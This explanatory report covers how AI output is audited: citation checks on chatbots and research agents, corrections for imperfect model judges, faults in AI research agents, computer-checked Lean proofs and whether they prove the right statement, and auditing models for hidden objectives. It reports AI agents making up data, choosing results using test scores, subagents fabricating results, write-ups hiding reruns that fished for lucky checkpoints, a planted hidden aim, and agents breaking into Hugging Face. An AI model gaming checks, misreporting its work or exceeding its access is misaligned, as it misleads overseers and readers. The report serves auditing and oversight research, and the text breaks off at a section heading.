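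Research tools, which search the web at length and write a report with citations, did worse. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models with a pipeline that checks whether a link works, whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the claim. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% as the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150.

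Other tests of research tools have produced different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one with citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests used different models, questions and scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues failed a claim even when the judge was only uncertain. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a link meant for one sentence could count against several. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a model first discards sentences it classifies as needing no citation, so the judge never checks any false sentences among them.

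A claim can also match its source and still be false, because the source may be wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them, so better sources alone would not fix the mismatches. A model judge also tends to miss what an answer leaves out, as it does with medical notes. It could pass ChatGPT's sentence about the 219 weather events, because both numbers are in the source. This kind of audit would often miss the context problems that journalists found in 14% of the answers in the EBU's study.

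### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A model judge can pass a false claim or flag a true one. Its sensitivity is the share of false claims that it flags, which is its detection rate. Its specificity is the share of true claims that it passes. The judge's flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

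true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 20% of claims, the estimated share of false claims is 0.10/0.70, or about 14%. In 1,000 claims, about 143 are false, and the judge flags 114 of them. It also flags 86 of the 857 true claims, for a total of 200.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the two measurements behind it. To obtain them, people have to grade a random sample that includes claims the judge passed, because its misses are among those claims. If the sample contains 100 true claims and the judge passes 90, its specificity is 90%, plus or minus about 6 points. That uncertainty alone means the estimate could be anywhere between 6% and 21%. Onweller and colleagues calibrated their judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, which is a small number for 14 models.

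Forum AI adjusted its judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. Agreement is less useful than sensitivity and specificity because it combines false alarms and missed errors in one figure. If the 86% holds for the factual grades, 14% of those verdicts are wrong. The true share of answers with an error would then be 16% instead of 30% if all the wrong verdicts were false alarms, or 44% if they were all misses.

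The judges' sensitivity and specificity cannot be the same for every chatbot. If both are 0.86, correcting for the judges' errors lowers the overall rate from 30% to 22%, but it lowers ChatGPT's rate from 9% to minus 7%, which is impossible. The judges must have wrongly flagged fewer of ChatGPT's answers than those values imply.

### Judges that share the model's mistakes

The correction assumes that the judge catches the audited model's errors as often as it caught those in the calibration sample. This may be untrue if the judge and the model learned from much of the same text. For example, if an assistant writes that Francis is pope because its training data ends before his death in April 2025, a judge that relies on memory and has similarly old training data will accept the claim.

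Suppose the auditors measured the sensitivity of 0.8 on errors that people wrote for the test, but the judge catches only half of the model's own errors because it shares the other half. It again flags 20% of claims. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the formula still gives an error rate of 14%, but with the correct value of 0.5 it gives 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The auditors cannot detect this discrepancy from the flagged rate. Adding more judges may not help much, since they also miss some of the same errors.

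Giving the judge evidence reduces the problem. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models checking claims from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Web search improved the results unevenly. But a judge can misread a page the same way the model did, or rely on the same unreliable website. Judges also tend to favour their own text, a bias that Onweller and colleagues tried to limit with strict scoring rules.

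To measure a judge's sensitivity, people need to check a random sample of the audited model's claims against the original sources, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They need a separate sample for each model they compare, and a new one whenever a model or the judge changes.

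## Research done by AI agents, judged with and without their records

A journalist can often check a claim in a news answer by opening the page it cites, but a claim about an experiment depends on code, data and decisions that the finished paper may not mention. This matters more now that AI agents can take a research project from idea to finished paper. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a system that wrote 166 papers about AI in its first public run. An auditor can judge such a paper from its text alone or ask for the logs and code as well. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much the extra records help.

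### Four faults in two research systems

The researchers examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can both carry out a machine-learning project without human help. They looked for four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks that make a method look good
- data leakage, which happens when a system learns from the test data that should measure its performance
- reporting only the most flattering measures of performance
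- choosing results after the fact, by trying many versions and reporting the one that did best on the test

The models inside these systems might have seen the answers to any public benchmark during training, so the researchers invented a new task. The systems had to sort rows of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject" according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

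To catch data leakage, they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a perfect method would then match only 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would mean something was wrong. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. In these runs it had made up its own data or used only part of what it was given, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and did not mention it in either paper. Neither system had trained on the test data, so leakage was not the cause.

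The researchers found stronger evidence that both systems use test results when they score candidate experiments and pick one to develop or report. Good practice is to choose using training and validation data, and to look at the test data only once, at the end. The researchers gave the systems five candidates at a time, then reversed the candidates' test scores so that the best one had the worst score. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. But after the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the originally best candidate in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and the originally worst in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory picked the originally best candidate in 43.5% of trials, down from 78.5%.

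A test score chosen this way can mislead even if it is genuine. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on a test with 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. If the methods' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. If a paper reports only that method, the extra 2.7 points will look like an improvement, although they are due to chance.

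The results for the other two faults were milder. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four of the 20 benchmarks on its list, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its benchmarks from the easiest group when it could see the best previous scores, and 18% when it could not. The researchers found no sign that either system deliberately hid an unflattering measure. But in all 20 runs where the instructions listed a particular one of two equally valid measures first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one. Readers can't tell from a finished paper whether a benchmark or measure was chosen carefully or taken from the top of a list.

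### What the logs and code added

Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor could find these faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without. The auditor was a model, a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written rules for recognising the fault. It judged the projects from the paper alone and also from the paper, logs and code.

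| Fault | Detection rate, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Detection rate, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misusing measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Choosing results after the fact | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The judge was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, about the same as chance, and 74.0% of the time with the logs and code as well. Its detection rate for results chosen after the fact more than doubled, because the logs list runs that a paper leaves out. The code helps with data leakage because it shows whether the test data went into training.

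The experiment made auditing easier than it would normally be, partly because the judge knew which fault to look for. Data leakage and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To create leakage, they rewrote the code to put test data into the training set and edited the logs to match. Planted faults can be more obvious than natural ones, and the logs recorded these accurately. The experiment also gave the judge the logs and code together, so its results don't show how much each helped.

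The judge is also an old model, and a newer one would probably make better use of the records. Without the records, though, no judge can find a failed run that the paper doesn't mention.

The 30% false-alarm rate would be a problem because most real projects may not have the fault. If 100 of every 1,000 projects have it, the judge would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound ones. Fewer than a quarter of its flags would be right, and somebody would have to investigate them all. But some apparent false alarms may deserve a look. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 flags that an automated auditor had raised on scientific code that counted as correct. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, while others came from contradictory instructions or weak tests in the benchmark.

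Newer agents have the same problem. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference. When other AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, the three agents' average scores fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. This fall alone is weak evidence, because the second group of reviewers may have been stricter. But the researchers also inspected the files, and found results that did not match them in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

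### Auditors who already knew the subject

People who know a subject well can find faults that a model judge would miss. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The original papers' lead authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of its papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

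One question was how to detect that a model for analysing tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He could see that from the paper, which he commended for its honesty about its limitations. He also noticed that the main text and an appendix described different detectors, but a reader would need the code to learn which one the agent used.

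The logs helped to explain why the papers were poor. In the other project, on controlling a language model's personality, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In both projects, it abandoned its most ambitious ideas within ten hours and left more than half of its model budget unused.

Before the experiment, 7 of 11 collaborators expected to find selective reporting, and 4 expected the agent to misreport an experiment. After reviewing the code and the raw record of the agent's work, the team found no evidence that it had hidden or misrepresented results to make its conclusions more attractive. They did find five cases in which a subagent, a helper to which the main agent had delegated work, made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check the subagents' work and caught all five, so readers of the final papers could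 not have known about them.

Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, or how well they handle more routine questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. The core team disclosed that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, the team released the reviews, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into similar problems.

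The agent's own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were poor, so this doesn't show whether the reviewer can tell good research from bad.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a study in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent technique that people had invented and neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

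Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye concluded that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". An auditor who only compared the reported scores with the results files might therefore have approved them.

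GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the highest score on the task without mentioning SDPO, the human technique. But the records showed that it had searched the code it was given for "SDPO", and Owen and Bye believe it was mostly relying on its memory of the published method.

This study used a single task, so it can't show how often agents' write-ups mislead. Owen and Bye also could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. Most auditors can't compare new research with a known answer, although the reruns would have been visible without one.

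Kirgis and colleagues found no such inflation, possibly because their agents had to persuade a reviewer, while Epoch AI's had to beat a numerical score, which lucky reruns can raise. The studies also used different models, and both were too small to show which difference mattered.

### A gain of 5.8 points on two different tests

An auditor seldom has time to read every log and repeat every experiment. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (2026) propose organising an agent's records so that the auditor can do the most useful low-effort checks first. In their invented example, an agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, while the baseline, an existing method used for comparison, scored 52.3. The agent claims a gain of 5.8 points, but the two scores come from different test sets, so the gain may only mean that one set was easier.

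A careful reviewer might rerun the agent's method, which takes about 40 minutes of computing, and be satisfied when it gives 58.1 again. Comparing two lines in the configuration files, which record the settings for each run, takes about three seconds and shows that one line contains "test" and the other "test_v1".

Qian and Ge would turn the agent's report into a graph that connects its claims to the evidence and to each other:

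| Claim | Evidence | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The method scored 58.1 | A results line with 0.581 and a configuration line with "test" | No other claim |
| The baseline scored 52.3 | A results line with 0.523 and a configuration line with "test_v1" | No other claim |
| The method gained 5.8 points | The evidence for the two scores | Both scores, measured on the same test |

Each link between a claim and a piece of evidence has a type, such as support or contradiction. Links between claims show whether one claim is a prerequisite for another, a comparison of others or a total of them. The graph also stores provenance, including the settings, tool calls and logs. In the example, both scores are accurate, and the error is in the comparison. Rerunning the method tests only the first claim. The graph marks the third claim as a comparison, so the auditor knows to look for differences between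 the two runs.

Their proposal splits verification cost into three parts. Representation cost is the effort of making a claim checkable, here by saving the configuration lines and linking them to the right claims. Checking cost is the three seconds needed to compare the lines or the 40 minutes needed for the rerun. Trust cost is the effort of finding out how reliable a check is and what it covers. For Luo and colleagues, this included preparing 800 labelled examples to measure their judge's mistakes.

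Qian and Ge give each part its own budget, because staff hours, computing time and storage have no common unit. Separating the parts also shows that a quick check can require a lot of preparation. The comparison takes three seconds only because somebody has already built the graph, and the example gives no figure for that work. In mathematics, a formal proof can make checking easy, but someone still has to confirm that it proves the right statement.

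The proposal is a research agenda, and Qian and Ge have not tested it on real reports. They acknowledge that software might drop context when it extracts a claim, or link the claim to the wrong evidence. A misleading graph could be worse than none if it leads an auditor to skip the original files.

### When the agent makes its own records

Qian and Ge also warn that the audited system produces much of the evidence auditors use, and that this evidence can look checkable without being more truthful. If the agent in their example had written "test" in both configuration files, the three-second comparison would have found nothing.

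This can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent may fail to save some evidence, or it may learn to produce whatever a particular check looks for because developers reward it for passing. An agent may also fabricate evidence on purpose. Any of these could produce a tidy graph with a source for every claim, and adding more metadata gives the agent more of the record to shape.

The edited logs in Luo and colleagues' experiment showed the planted faults, so the 78% detection rate doesn't apply to an agent whose logs conceal what it did.

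Auditors can reduce the risk by relying on records that the agent cannot alter. Tang and colleagues point out that deviations from a plan are hard to detect when the same agent runs the experiments and reports on them. In their system, a separate program hands out the experiments one at a time, records progress and checks that the outputs are complete. Zhang and colleagues gave their AI reviewers read-only access to the files so the reviewers could not change the evidence either.

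An auditor can also check the records by running the code again. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that compares an agent's paper with its code by reading and running the code. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that, among other checks, compares a paper's description of its method with the code and looks for code that breaks the rules of the task, for example by containing the answers to known test cases. Such checks can catch a false number or a misdescribed method, but rerunning the final code doesn't show how many earlier attempts the agent discarded. To find that out, an auditor needs a complete list of the computing jobs, preferably from whoever runs the computers. This list is also better evidence than the agent's own commentary, including Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

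## Computer-checked proofs and whether they prove the right statement

An auditor can check an AI's mathematical proof without seeing the AI's logs or knowing how it found the argument. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is true, no matter how many attempts failed first. In an experiment, by contrast, leaving failed runs out of the paper can make the results misleading. A computer can check the proof, but people still have to confirm that the theorem it checked is the one they care about.

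### How Lean checks a proof

In a formal proof, software checks every step against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives several famous examples, including the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, the most popular language for this work among mathematicians is Lean. Checking a theorem in Lean involves four things:

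- the statement, which expresses the theorem in Lean's precise language
- the proof, which can be any length and come from any source
- the kernel, a small program that checks each step of the proof
- the axioms, which are the assumptions the proof starts from

People have to trust Lean's kernel, but not whoever wrote the proof. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain that this makes Lean well suited to AI-assisted mathematics.

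An author can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", and Lean will still process the file but treat the gap as an extra axiom. As the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* point out, anyone can therefore find the gap by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most proofs use definitions from Mathlib, a shared library that human experts check.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

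The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros are complex numbers with a real part of ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, more than anyone could read in a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that both the statement and the proof were correct. They used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post published eight days before the proof.

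| Question | Check | What the check established |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib | It means the same as the Riemann hypothesis |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | The code is complete, and others can reproduce the result |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's statement | The code does not prove a different theorem under the same name |
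| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent programs checked the exported proof | Every step follows from the axioms |

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no hidden gaps. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them identical. An altered copy of Mathlib could have given the name "RiemannHypothesis" to an easier statement.

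The communities used several checkers because a kernel is software and can have bugs, including ones that let a false proof through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but wrote a new checker, con-leche, to address the risk. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. It checked all 17 million lines' worth of exported proof in under four minutes on a large computer.

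Some checks did not pass at first. An older version of con-leche could not check the proof because it did not support one of the proof's constructions. Another checker reached its step limit on five files. Sutherland recorded both problems and explained why neither was a rejection. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof, and the five files passed with a higher step limit.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, both ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose AI had found the proof. Separate programs checked the proof, and both mathematicians published what others need to repeat the runs. Using Claude Code would be a serious weakness if Claude had judged the proof itself.

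The checks did not explain the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a 265-page draft guide for human readers, still assumes thirteen hypotheses without proving them. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before they had a complete explanation they could read.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version with only 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that its theorem statements were identical to the originals and that six checkers had accepted it. It rewrites the same argument, so it adds little certainty to the result, but it makes the verification much easier to repeat. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful machine, while the short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary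 one.

### Claim, artefact and verdict

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes between a claim, an artefact and a verdict, which are easy to confuse. The claim is what an author states in words, formulas or tables. The artefact is what the computer runs, such as a theorem in Lean or a statistical script. The verdict is the result, such as "proof accepted". A good checker gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it cannot establish whether the artefact matches the claim, which is called fidelity here.

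Some mismatches are easy to catch. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a formal version about natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement, but no proof of it will pass Lean's check.

A mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one is more dangerous when the formal statement is true, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement. Eigner and colleagues take three examples from Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, a paper on using AI to translate mathematics into Lean.

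In a simple invented example, an author writes that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and an AI translating the statement into Lean replaces "odd" with "prime". There are also infinitely many primes, so Lean can accept a proof of the mistranslated statement.

In another example, Lean accepts a proof about a number that doesn't exist. Suppose a text defines n as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If the text then defines r as 1/(n + 1), r equals 1 in Lean, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is correct, but r is undefined in the text because n doesn't exist.

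The third example comes from a real proof. OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It published both a written proof and a Lean proof. One step of the written proof bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of another function, F. The closest Lean result uses m + 5:

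written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here N⁻¹F is the function that the step bounds, C and K are constants that depend on m, and the subscript is the highest order of derivative included in the size. The Lean version is weaker because it requires a bound on one more derivative of F.

Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows OpenAI's theorem is correct, and they don't say whether the written proof contains a mistake. They object that Lean checked a different argument, so the check doesn't apply to the written proof. They also found a later step where the two proofs differ in both the bound and the method of proving it.

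Such differences arise easily because an AI can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT found the correct factorisation and returned a valid Lean proof. An author who saw only that Lean had accepted the new proof might conclude that the original was sound.

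A computer-checked proof shows that a theorem is true if the formal statement matches the claim. Authors who want to know whether their own written proof is correct also need the formal argument to match the written one.

### Statements that people can inspect

Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The zeta function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the line excludes 1 to keep this artificial value from affecting the statement. A number theorist who knows some Lean can compare the line with a textbook in minutes.

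The line still depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but there is good reason to trust that definition too. Loeffler and Stoll described the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody had adjusted it to make this proof work. Their project also proved known results about zeta and related functions, which would have been difficult with faulty definitions.

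Alpöge's release also proves four other theorems, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, the release defines these four statements instead of taking them from Mathlib. They need more scrutiny because they came with the proof. Rubinstein printed them in full and explained why they mean what mathematicians take them to mean.

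Other famous theorems are much harder to inspect. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it, and Xena estimates that a reader would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm what the theorem states. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Many mistakes would have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove, but the proof can't rule out a mistake that made the statement weaker.

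### What no algorithm can decide

Software can help to compare a claim with its translation, but Bastounis and colleagues prove that it cannot settle every case. Their proof extends the example of the number that doesn't exist. Take any equation with whole-number coefficients in ten variables:

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

A text could then define n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. Before translating the text, a program has to determine whether such a number exists. No algorithm can do this correctly for every equation. This would be impossible even for an algorithm that could somehow solve the halting problem by deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop.

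It follows that no algorithm can always decide whether a translation is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation harder than any computational problem, but the proof covers only a translator that must answer in every case, either with a faithful translation or with a correct report that none is possible. It doesn't rule out a program that translates many texts correctly and replies "don't know" to the rest, or make any particular translation impossible to check. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, doesn't depend on the existence of some unknown number.

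The result also gives limited support for putting a person in charge. People may be as unable as a computer to tell whether n exists. But many questions about fidelity concern what an author meant, and the author can answer those.

### Auditing the translation

Eigner and colleagues propose a fidelity audit that compares each claim with the artefact behind it. They tested one example, the claim that "the largest value of f(x) = xe⁻ˣ on [0, ∞) is 0.37", with three mathematical tools but did not carry out the audit. It would go roughly as follows.

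Before any tool runs, the auditor copies the claim word for word, along with its assumptions, so that an AI can't later replace it with an easier one. The auditor also lists every reading of anything ambiguous. Here, 0.37 could be exact or rounded. The largest value is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. In the test, Lean disproved the exact reading and proved that the largest value lies between 0.365 and 0.375.

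Next, the auditor translates the Lean theorem literally into ordinary language. The auditor must not use the reasoning of the AI that wrote it, because that reasoning could repeat the original misunderstanding. Suppose the translation is "1/e lies between 0.365 and 0.375". This is true, but it doesn't mention the function or the range of x, so someone must have worked out the largest value beforehand without having Lean check it. The auditor's translation can also be wrong, so a match with the original claim doesn't prove that the theorem states that claim correctly.

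The auditor then changes one assumption at a time and runs the check again. For example, requiring x to be at least 2 lowers the function's largest value to 2/e², or about 0.27, so the theorem about the rounded value should fail. If the check still passes, the artefact is not using the range stated in the claim.

Every mismatch goes into a deviation log with its location and severity. A changed statement is critical and halts the audit until a person decides what to do. A changed number, such as m + 5 instead of m + 4, is major. Each claim then gets one of five labels: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem would probably be labeled "proof changed". The step with the extra derivative, if audited separately, would be labeled "statement changed".

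The audit leaves ambiguous readings to a person. Only the author can say whether they meant 0.37 as a rounded value. If they meant it as exact, the paper needs a correction.

Eigner and colleagues have not measured how many mismatches this procedure finds or how much time it takes. In their software, one AI writes the artefacts for all the tools and also reads them back, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. The same problem arises when AI models used as judges agree on a wrong answer. Eigner and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer, and testing it on claims whose correct verdict is already known.

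### A correct calculation on the wrong people

A statistical analysis can fail in the same way. Suppose 400 people enrol in a training course, 250 of them finish it, and 200 pass. A report should give the pass rate among everyone who enrolled, which is 50%. But the AI's script drops anyone without a final mark, so it divides 200 by 250 and reports 80%.

The script runs without an error and gives a correct margin of error for those 250 people, about 5 percentage points either way. Repeating the analysis in another statistical program would also give 80% if the new script dropped the same people. Eigner and colleagues have their statistical tools check that they are all using the same data file, but here the file is complete and the mistake is in the script.

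A fidelity audit would have a good chance of finding this error. An auditor who read the script literally would see that it calculates the pass rate "among people with a final mark", which is not what the report was supposed to give. The auditor could also add 50 invented dropouts to a copy of the data. The true pass rate would fall to 44%, but the script would still report 80%.

Statistics also lacks Lean's protection against false statements. Lean will never accept a proof that 80% of these 400 people passed, but a statistical program will calculate a percentage for any group it receives.

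### Hundreds of manuscripts at once

In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts. According to Eigner and colleagues, about 42% of the main results had Lean formalisations, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have issues. Mathematicians would have to referee the unformalised results, which can take months for a single difficult paper.

The formalised results need less work, but someone still has to check what Lean proved. Xena, whose count of the release differs slightly, reports that for around 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not said that the code always covered the main theorem, and Xena had no reason to expect that the remaining checks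 would fail. Three papers have been withdrawn because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

Comparing a formal statement with its paper is far quicker than refereeing a proof. If each comparison took an expert an hour, an assumed figure, 290 would take about seven working weeks. Statements that depend on thousands of lines of new definitions would take much longer.

Using other AIs to make the comparison has already gone badly once. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with AI models doing most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a reader who examined it, quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. This was one reader's account of one book, though another reader made similar complaints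 about a different part of the project. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that formalising everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage.

Eigner and colleagues would have people focus on claims with ambiguous wording, doubtful translations or disagreement between tools. This would save time, but a claim that every tool misread in the same way would not be flagged. Experts would therefore also need to check a random sample of the unflagged results. If they checked 60 and found no mismatch, the error rate among the rest could still be about 5%, by the rule of three.

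## An audit experiment on an opaque model

Anyone can inspect the steps of a Lean proof. Anyone with a copy of a language model can also record all the exact steps it computes, but the record is a vast collection of numbers that doesn't show why the model gave a particular answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could discover a model's reasons anyway. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it, and three of the teams found the aim.

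### Why the numbers don't give reasons

A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results, which change with the input. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights.

Developers write the program that trains a neural network, but training sets the network's weights, so nobody chooses what each weight represents. In an ordinary program for assessing loans, an auditor can search for the line that rejects applicants under 21. A neural network that has learned the same rule may spread it over thousands of weights that also contribute to other calculations. The auditor might see one activation rise from 0.2 to 0.9 when the applicant is 20 without knowing whether it represents age, being a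 student, or something else that young applicants share.

### Levels of access

What auditors can learn depends on what the developer lets them see.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box access) | Send inputs and check the answers | How the model behaves on inputs nobody tried |
| Stated reasoning and logs | Read the model's working and trace its actions | Whether the text reflects the actual computation |
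| Internal activity and weights | Look for signs of particular concepts, alter them and see what changes | Whether the auditor has interpreted the numbers correctly |
| Training data | Search for the origin of a behaviour | Whether the text the auditor found caused the behaviour |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends that auditors also see the developer's documentation and internal test results, which help them design better tests of their own.

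An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that access to a model's weights and code usually doesn't include its training data. In July 2026, AI agents in a test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning but could not send a prompt to the main model involved. They therefore could not test whether the model would do the same thing again.

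### How the aim was planted

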